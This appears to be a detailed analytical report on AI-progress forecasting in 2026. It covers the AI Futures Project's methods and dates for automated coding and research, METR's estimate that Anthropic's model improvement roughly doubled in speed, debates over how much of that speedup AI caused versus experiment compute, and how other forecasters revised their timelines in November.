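Much of the extra code may be worth less than the old code. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.8 times as long for the same job, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2x. Researchers may also be producing tools they would not have bothered to write by hand, or writing code because it has become more fun. Kwa settled on about 2.5x, and others at METR disagreed.

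Kwa's figure covers all of a researcher's work, so the uplift for coding alone should be higher, which makes Kokotajlo's 2x look cautious. Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress, but this doesn't contradict the higher coding uplift, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. A formula of Greenblatt's that Kwa used implies that making researchers 2.8x as productive would speed up progress by less than 1.8x.

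The same code data provide a check on the doubling time. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. His simplest formula takes the square roots, which gives uplifts of about 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. The extra speed (the uplift minus one) doubled every 3.6 months on average, close to the corrected survey figure. But growth slowed over the period, from a doubling time of just over two months to one of eight months. With eight-month doublings and Kokotajlo's other inputs, AC would arrive in June 2029, so Kokotajlo's date depends on whether the slowdown in the last quarter was temporary.

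### Whether a large speedup means no more programmers

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why any speedup should lead a company to lay off its engineers. AI that makes each programmer 100 times as fast may produce nothing without programmers. A reply under the post argued that AIs are gradually taking over more of the work until they can do all of it, so the speedup is a reasonable guide to how much work is left.

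The reply is consistent with a simple model in which AI does its share of the coding instantly. A 20x uplift then means people still do a twentieth of their former work. Whether a company could manage without them depends on what that work is. If it is routine checking, AI might take it over within months. But if it is deciding what to build and noticing when the AI has misunderstood, uplift could go far beyond 20x while the last few engineers remained indispensable. The reader later added that the error could be in the opposite direction, because managers might ask AI directly for software long before programmers became 32 times as fast.

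In the full AI Futures Model, the group handles this by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task. The forecaster enters current uplift and its current growth rate, and the model calculates how capable AI must be to do all of them without people. In the median case, uplift is 32x at that point. Kokotajlo used 20x in the simple version because the full model doesn't account for the possibility that AIs could do some tasks less efficiently than people would.

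In the full model, growth also speeds up as AC approaches, which more than offsets the higher requirement. With Kokotajlo's settings, its uplift method put AC in October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple version did. The 80% interval ran from November 2026 to May 2031.

### Revenue as a third method

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift. The group related the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so this matches Anthropic's record of tenfold annual growth. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when an AC arrives and finds when the trend would reach that amount.

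That guess matters about as much as the required uplift does. The group expected growth to slow and used median rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At those rates, a forecaster who thinks the required revenue is ten times higher gets a date 14 to 17 months later.

Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. A company can earn more by raising prices or by shifting chips from research to customers. Competition can hold revenue down while the models get better. The group acknowledged that its method leaves out profit margins and how companies divide their chips. Readers raised similar doubts, and one thought revenue was the least trustworthy of the three methods because some revenue came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers.

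### The August dates

Each author weighted the three methods, with uplift counting most. Kokotajlo gave it about half the total. These were their forecasts for AC after all adjustments:

| Forecaster | Median, April 2026 | Median, August 2026 | 80% interval, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
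| Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Lifland and colleagues described this as little change. Kokotajlo's date moved by about seven months, and his expected wait was now only 15 months. Some of the change may come from the new condition that nobody deliberately slows development.

Some corrections slowed the forecast. The model had predicted progress that was too fast because it ignored how much AI was already contributing, and the group fixed this. It also added the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect, which made very rapid progress after AC less likely. According to one reader's comparison, the probability Kokotajlo gave to TED-AI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%, although his median date for AC moved earlier.

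Lifland again set his date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, but by less than in 2025 because the group had tested this model more thoroughly. Halstead, publishing a prediction for the first time, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%. In November all three revised their forecasts again and came to think a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027.

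### Three methods, one forecaster

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue "independently" gave nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. The agreement made him slightly more confident, and he moved his date one month earlier because the pace of *AI 2027* pointed to mid-2027.

The agreement between these three methods is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Each is used only to set how capable an AC must be, and the same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same forecasts of computing power and staff. If chips become scarcer than forecast, all three dates will be too early. The measurements also overlap, because Anthropic's recent models lengthened METR's time horizons, raised the survey answers and brought in the revenue. The pace of *AI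 2027* adds less evidence than an independent fourth method would, because time horizon, uplift and revenue are among the measures it averages.

The larger difficulty is that one person, Kokotajlo, chose the endpoint for each method, and nobody has observed any of the three endpoints. He had published dates for years and had a good idea of what he expected, and the uplift method is flexible enough for those expectations to affect the result. He would have got May 2027 if he had taken the Anthropic survey at face value and used 4x and 3.5 months, and June 2030 if he had used 1.2x and seven months. Since each method allows a range of about three years, the closeness of the three results may reflect the forecaster's consistency as much as the evidence about AI.

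The AI Futures Project wrote in a footnote that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland was an exception because he had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

A better test would have a different person set the inputs for each method without seeing the other results. The August forecasts contain a weaker version of this test, because three people applied the same methods to much the same evidence. Their medians ranged over 26 months, from November 2027 to January 2030. That spread is far larger than the differences between Kokotajlo's three methods, although some of it comes from Lifland's and Halstead's allowances for errors in the model.

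## METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed

The August forecasts depended heavily on how much AI was speeding up work inside AI companies, which the AI Futures Project had to estimate from staff surveys and counts of code. On 5 November 2026, after an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, METR reported that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Several forecasters responded within days by moving their dates earlier, while critics questioned how much of the speedup AI had caused.

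### What METR could see and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, together working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

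Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included the benchmark scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its research, and forecasts of a future model's results. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

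Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information before publication, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full report might not reach a firm answer.

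### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1x to 2.9x |
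| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

METR's newer trend line rises by about 29 points a year, so the older one rose by about 15. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken roughly two years. *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong points out that a straight line on the index corresponds to an exponential on METR's time-horizon chart (dprkay, 2026). If that relationship holds, doubling the slope halves the doubling time, for example from four months to two.

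AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure best.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the rise since then is only a correction and 1.9x is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the Anthropic-only figure the better measure of progress.

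The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. According to METR (2026), one of them, labelled "Model 3 Early", was a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR published its evaluation of that model four days after the main report.

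A jump could still explain part of the change. When dprkay redrew the chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after the jump, to give the new model time to affect research, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay concluded that the current pace might well be twice the old one, but that 1.5 times was closer for much of 2026.

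An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more computing power than Anthropic's trend predicted, and that later models could therefore return to a slower pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That answers the suggestion if it applies to the jump as well as the steeper slope, but dprkay was unsure whether it does.

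### Why a factor of two matters to Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

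In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

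METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the evidence did not support a firm claim that the models were below the threshold.

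### What else could have caused the acceleration

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If that share applies to the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7x. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain and says that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra reads the report as saying that progress may have sped up for several reasons at first, but AI is the main reason it is still fast. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this.

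The published interviews show some of the disagreement inside the company. dprkay counted 11 researchers whom METR quotes on the subject. Two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

One possible explanation for the speed-up is reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, the user nostalgebraist points out that the index for the best models from any company had already started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, also linked that acceleration to reasoning models. Almost all of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. The trend for Anthropic's models steepened by a similar amount, but not until late 2025.

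nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, and the best models overall are not now improving at four times the original rate, as they would be if agents had doubled the pace a second time. This would also help explain METR's lower figure for all developers, since their trend before October 2025 already includes OpenAI's acceleration.

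The argument gives good reason to doubt that the chart alone can identify the cause. It is weaker against METR's overall conclusion, because METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI. METR allows that other causes may have contributed in late 2025, which is compatible with a delayed gain from reinforcement learning at the start of the acceleration.

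### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI did cause most of a doubling, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive, and Cotra estimated how much more.

Overall progress here means growth in effective compute, the product of training compute and the gains from better algorithms. Suppose training compute and algorithms each contribute one doubling a year. For overall progress to double in speed, from two doublings a year to four, while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, three times their old pace. If algorithms were already responsible for two thirds of progress, the same calculation gives 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

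Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments, which Cotra assumes matter about equally:

*pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)*

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

Diminishing returns raise the required uplift further, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power were enough to offset this. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift needed today is about 10x, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

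A 10x uplift in this sense means that the company would do as well without AI if every employee could think, type and hold meetings ten times as fast, without burning out. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration. It would help much more than having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way.

Because the calculation squares the pace of algorithms, small differences in METR's estimate become large differences in labour. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the figures METR considered, assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration and that algorithms had supplied between half and two thirds of progress:

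| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms needed | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x, lowest of METR's other analyses | about 1.2x | 1.3x to 1.4x |
| 1.4x, all developers | 1.6x to 1.8x | 2.6x to 3.2x |
| 1.5x, bottom of the interval | 1.8x to 2x | 3.1x to 4x |
| 1.9x, main estimate | 2.4x to 2.8x | 5.5x to 7.8x |
| 2.8x, top of the interval | 3.7x to 4.6x | 14x to 21x |

METR's 95% interval thus corresponds to a range of 3x to 21x before diminishing returns. Cotra's 10x is a reasonable central figure given her assumptions, but the index barely constrains it.

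### The 12x that staff reported

Cotra found that the 10x figure "lines up surprisingly well" with Anthropic employees' own estimates. In informal Slack polls, employees clicked an emoji to show how many times faster the newest model made them. By October 2026, the reported speedup had reached 12x.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already said that the report's survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. An emoji poll has most of the same problems. METR's first trial with programmers had also shown that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

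Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, since people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours, and it would probably have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speedup, but only for one short stretch of work that suited AI.

METR has since piloted a method that measures speedup experimentally instead of relying on people's impressions. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. The speedup over working without AI would be larger, because Opus 4.6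 was already useful. But the pilot used a single task whose result a computer can score, the kind of task AI does best, so it cannot show how much faster a whole research programme goes.

### Whether experiment compute grew too

Cotra's square depends on experiment compute having stayed on trend, and Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly did not. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself raise the overall pace to 1.24x.

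Anthropic had a good reason to increase its experiment budget. A researcher who can write and launch experiments several times as fast gets more out of additional chips, so a company that saw large gains from AI would want to move chips towards research. Tadepalli argues that it would be odd if Anthropic had noticed such gains and not raised the budget above its earlier trend.

A follow-up puts numbers on this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula:

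*software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45*

If AI multiplies labour by the same factor as the company multiplies experiment compute, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

The effect on Cotra's calculation is even larger. When labour and experiment compute rise together, the required labour speedup no longer has to be squared. An overall pace of 1.9x then requires a labour speedup of only 2.4x to 2.8x before diminishing returns, instead of 5.5x to 7.8x. The lower range is much closer to what Thomas Kwa had estimated from Anthropic's code in the second quarter.

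But Anthropic probably couldn't increase experiment compute that much. Chips are scarce, and any given to researchers are unavailable for training or for paying customers. If experiment compute rose above its trend only by the cube root of the labour speedup, AI would account for about 63% of the acceleration under the same formula. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers more than research, so it doesn't show whether the share for experiments went up.

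Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes instead that growth in labour has accelerated but growth in compute has not. Davidson concludes that progress can roughly double in speed without running into a shortage of compute. This would refute economists who expect such a shortage to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, METR's report is much weaker evidence against those economists.

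How much of the speedup AI caused is also somewhat ambiguous. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, it would have had less reason to buy the chips without AI. One can reasonably credit AI with the combined effect of the added labour and compute, or only with labour's direct contribution. For a forecast, it matters more whether the speedup required the extra compute. If it did, future gains from AI will speed up progress as much as they did this year only if the supply of chips for experiments keeps growing faster than before.

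### Trade-offs that a large speedup implies

Tadepalli calculated that a 7x labour speedup would be enough to explain the acceleration METR credits to AI, but later decided that 7x was implausible. The reason was that, under Greenblatt's model, a company with a 7x speedup would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its frontier models.

These percentages can be reproduced from the formula above if quadrupling the number of researchers is worth as much as doubling everyone's speed. The same rules give the trade-offs for other speedups:

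| Labour speedup from AI | Researchers the company would give up | Experiment compute it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 41% | 27% |
| 2x | 75% | 57% |
| 4x | 94% | 82% |
| 7x | 98% | 91% |
| 12x | 99% | 95% |

Tadepalli expects Anthropic's researchers would reject the trades in the 7x row, which would mean they do not really believe in speedups as large as those they report. The question is a useful check because people have to weigh AI against something they already value. But Tadepalli is guessing how those researchers would answer.

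OpenAI did survey its own researchers, for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a labour speedup of about 1.3x, and this agreement between two different questions supports the method. A speedup of that size would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%.

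The 1.3x is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 12x, because the OpenAI question asked only about the improvement since GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025 and was already a capable coding model. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total would be about 2x. But for the total to reach 7x, GPT-5.2 would have to have made them more than five times as fast, which few people believed at the time. The answers also come from a different company, whose internal models may help researchers less than Anthropic's do.

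Other OpenAI data also look inconsistent with a doubling. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI researchers' use of AI has risen about tenfold since July and that a naive reading of the code data would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, yet the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, a large effect at one company should be visible at the other. However, the experiments may have become bigger or better chosen, which a simple count would miss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had warned in September that overall progress would probably grow less than its measures of code and experiments.

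Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, although people had assumed that its weaker internal models would leave it further behind. This suggests that AI help does not yet decide which company is ahead. But a company can also catch up by copying known methods or using more chips, so Google DeepMind's progress is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI.

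The objections make 7x to 12x look too high but do little to weaken METR's estimate of the overall pace. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, who had been sceptical of the earlier 4x survey, had expected an overall speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR's central figure is well above that range, whatever the cause of the speedup.

### The data that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is how much compute Anthropic has used for experiments each quarter since early 2024. If it stayed on trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's main objection fails and the labour speedup must be large. If it rose to two or three times the trend, a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the doubling. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's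 own figures. Resolving the dispute would also require figures for earlier quarters, because a snapshot cannot show a change in trend.

Anthropic could also ask its researchers OpenAI's question, preferably with a comparison to having no AI. If they would give up only a third of their compute, the 12x in the Slack polls would be hard to take seriously. It would be better still to run a larger version of METR's randomised pilot, using projects that take weeks and need judgement about what to try.

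Future index scores will provide some of the evidence without any disclosure. If Anthropic's acceleration is mainly a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, the company's index should keep rising at about 29 points a year, just as OpenAI's line stayed roughly straight after its own break in 2024. If AI is causing most of the acceleration and its contribution keeps growing, Anthropic's line should steepen again during 2027.

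## Who moved in November 2026 and who did not

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts for the second time in three months. Everyone who wrote the update now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Other well-known forecasters changed their dates over the following days. Those who kept later dates mostly doubted that automating AI research would soon produce AI that is good at everything else.

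### How far the AI Futures Project moved

In a late-November podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. That puts his median about a year earlier than it was in August.

Lifland moved further. His August median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, and his median for SAR can't have been earlier, because an SAR must also be able to do all the coding. He now expects SAR by the end of 2027, so his date moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

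The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Even 35% is well above the 23% Kokotajlo gave in August.

Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. METR's figures imply that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its past rate. With Kokotajlo's August settings, the group's model had given a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, and the chance was even lower with the other authors' settings.

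Under the assumptions Cotra used, researchers would have to work four to six times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, before accounting for diminishing returns.

凤凰网 reports that the group also used its model to reproduce the general trend of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that the speedup from AI reaches 1.7x there in about April 2027. If METR is right, the real world is five months ahead of the scenario.

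In August the same group had estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but that average also included measures such as company valuations. The November comparison covers only the speedup from AI, which in February had looked far behind schedule. Some of the change since then must come from how poorly anyone outside the companies could measure that speedup.

### Six ways to reach a date

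The group published its update quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. It used several methods, most of them simple:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
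| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | mid-2028 |

The taste method extends the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, without assuming that AI will speed up research any further. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its settings. A forecaster can reach 2027 without believing in a runaway feedback loop if Anthropic keeps up the pace METR measured and the estimate of AI's current taste is about right.

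The automation method uses a graph from Anthropic of how much of the company's research work AI does and how independently. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites one figure from the graph, that Claude "led" more than 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 100% in February 2028. Progress of this kind often follows an S-curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle, and one drawn through the same two points reaches 99% around the end of May 2027. The group's date of late 2027 lies between the two. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work may be harder to hand over than the first quarter was.

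In its method based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group observes that each extra point on the index must recently have raised uplift by a larger factor than before, and assumes that this factor will keep rising at the same rate. The resulting date is December 2027 if the uplift reported by staff is accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speedup happened within 12 months, and the date is July 2027.

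Extrapolating from the staff reports themselves gives the latest date in the table, even though many people think those reports are inflated. Lifland and colleagues agreed that the reports might be too optimistic, but also thought that an exponential curve might rise too slowly because it leaves out how automation speeds up further automation.

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster without needing a growing supply of chips. Forecasters with later dates mainly dispute whether this will happen, and the model can't settle that dispute because it assumes that it will.

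### Why filtering gives February 2027

To account for METR's report, the group kept the same ranges for its full model's settings but discarded every run that didn't match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026. Few runs had reached that speedup, so the remaining ones are unusual in that AI was already very good at research. Half of them reach SAR by February 2027.

That is earlier than the straight-line date for two reasons. The surviving runs usually start with AI that has better research taste. In the median surviving run, AI's taste already matched the median researcher's in September 2026. Research also keeps speeding up in these runs as AI takes over more of it.

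A rough calculation shows how much each reason matters. In the group's model, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, according to *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026). Suppose that a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median one. (In a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is that far above the middle.) An AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would catch up with the best after a year at the 2025 pace, or after seven months at 1.7 times that pace, which gives April 2027. If the pace keeps rising, February is plausible. An AI that started one standard deviation lower would need more than nine months at 1.7 times the 2025 pace, which gives the end of June, close to the straight-line method's July.

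The group then filtered the runs a second time, keeping only those in which AI was also speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. This made the forecast later because the forecast depends on how fast the speedup grows between May and November. Most runs that pass the November test are below 1.2x in May, so their speedup has to grow faster to reach 1.7x by November than it does in the runs the second filter keeps.

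Going from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November raises the extra speed (the speedup minus 1) from 0.2 to 0.7, which means it doubles about every 3.3 months. If the May figure had been 1.1x, the extra speed would have risen from 0.1 to 0.7, doubling every 2.1 months. If growth continued at these rates after November, the speedup would reach 3x in five months at the slower rate and in a little over three months at the faster one.

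One good reason to give February 2027 less weight than the straight-line dates is that filtering treats 1.7x as certain, although METR was unsure of both the overall pace and AI's share of the acceleration. 凤凰网 notes that METR published a curve to support its 1.9x figure for the overall pace but much less evidence for the 1.7x. Tadepalli's later accounting credits AI with 44% of the acceleration rather than 80%, which would make the speedup from AI about 1.4x.

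Filtering also assumes that the model's structure is sound and only its settings were off. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, its structure may be wrong, and then the surviving runs are wrong too. The group looked for explanations of both kinds but could not reach strong conclusions. It also seems doubtful that AI had a median researcher's taste in September, because designing AI evaluations takes this kind of judgement and METR rated even the newer models as only borderline at it.

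### Other forecasts from the same month

Several other people gave new forecasts in November. The column of earlier figures has gaps because not everyone had published one for the same milestone:

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Earlier | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least equals the best experts in every field | at least the better part of a decade away | by 2030 |
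| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | no figure | about a one-in-three chance within a year |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 | no figure | under 50%, "but not so far under" |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2045, for remote work only | 2040 |

Patel's change is the most surprising, because in 2025 he was the best-known advocate of longer timelines. His median date for AI that could learn on the job was then 2032. He now expects AI to achieve something harder before that date. He thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and might be months away. He expects AI that matches the best experts in every field to follow soon afterwards, by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

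His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, he writes, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was automating proofs but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem even without those abilities.

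He then argues that AI research suits such a system even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a new concept like group theory far more than the answer to a random conjecture. An AI company mainly wants recipes that measurably make training cheaper or models smarter, and cares little whether anyone understands why they work.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. He cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier, because several had already seen the value of its central idea. A tireless system that knows the whole literature might find many such combinations.

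The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but a computer can check a proof with very little computation, whereas testing a training recipe at full scale takes a lot of expensive computing power. Greenblatt's experiments in the spring had also suggested that AI was bad at choosing which research ideas to pursue, even when the results were easy to check. Patel's argument holds only if newer models are much better at choosing, or so fast and persistent that choosing well matters less.

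Patel also points out that over the summer, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. That shows how much they wanted the help, but not how much faster their research went.

Three days after his essay, Patel published *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI and had recently joined its board. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued without a slowdown. By superintelligence he meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. His estimate is close to the lowest figure any AI Futures forecaster gave for TED-AI before 2028.

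Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's main reason for worrying about the very short term. Christiano says AI companies are automating more and more of their own development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour they can put into it. Cotra had made a similar point the day after METR's report came out, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

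In the same interview, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed. In August, the AI Futures Project had relied partly on revenue, but its forecast already assumed that revenue growth would slow, so a slowdown alone would not count against the forecast.

Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also suspected that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He asked whether it had taken "three people from METR" to make them believe the companies.

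That complaint is only partly fair, because outsiders could not see the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. But anyone who had believed the company's statements would already have expected a speedup well above the August model's prediction, and would have needed to revise their forecast less in November.

### Whether automated AI research leads to expertise in everything

The AI Futures forecasts for SAR and TED-AI are close together. Someone who gives a 60% chance of SAR in 2027 and a 40% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year must think TED-AI has a two-in-three chance of following by year's end if SAR arrives in 2027. The TED-AI forecast therefore depends heavily on how long the step from SAR takes.

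Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence on this step. Many people with late dates already accepted that AI might automate AI research, but expected progress to slow afterwards for lack of data from other fields. Nothing METR found should change their minds about that slowdown. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but admits to not having thought about it enough to argue for it in full.

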